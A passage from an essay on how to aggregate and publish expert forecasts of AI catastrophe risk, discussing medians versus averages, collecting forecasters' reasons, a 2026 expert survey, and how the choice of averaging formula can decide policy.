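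Suppose nineteen members of a forecasting panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the twentieth says 40%, because she has seen managers switch off a monitoring tool to meet a deadline. The median stays at 2% and the average rises to only 3.9%. If the others hear her reason, they can ask how common such incidents are. Some of them might then raise their estimates, or she might learn that the incident was unusual and lower hers.

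Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend collecting people's reasons along with their judgements. Reasons also help readers decide how confident to be. If a machine-learning researcher and a safety inspector both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe from separate evidence, their agreement supports that estimate more than agreement between two people who have read the same book. If well-informed people disagree widely, everyone has some reason to be less sure.

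The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its LEAP panel's survey of May and June 2026 summarises the forecasters' reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. That disagreement is largely about institutions, so a regulator or a hospital manager might have something to add.

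The survey also covered the loss of democracy, which Carlsmith's definition left out. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Publishing this estimate next to the one for mass death lets readers who fear dictatorship more than extinction find the figure that matters to them.

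A published spread of views has drawbacks too. Journalists can pick out its most frightening number as easily as they can quote a social media post. Listing every view side by side can also make a fringe opinion look as respectable as a well-supported one. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite earlier work by Fazelpour and a co-author that suggests a balanced presentation when competing views are equally justified and a proportional one when there is a justified consensus. People disagree about which of these situations applies to extinction from AI. An organiser could at least state how many people hold each view, and avoid presenting three data workers as a survey of the profession.

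Averaging forecasts remains useful for questions whose answers people can check. If a panel forecasts the number of serious AI accidents next year, its average will probably be more accurate than most members' individual forecasts, and the organisers can find out whether adding nurses or data workers made the average more accurate.

An official who needs a number for extinction risk could do the calculation once with each camp's estimate. Suppose a pause in AI development is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. The pause is then justified at the concerned group's estimate of 20% but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. It is justified at the ordinary average of the two, about 10%, but not at the geometric average of the odds, which gives about 1.7%. An official who used either average would therefore side with one camp by choosing a formula. If both estimates were published, the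 official would have to say openly which camp to believe, or why the country should prepare for the worse case, and the public could argue with the answer.
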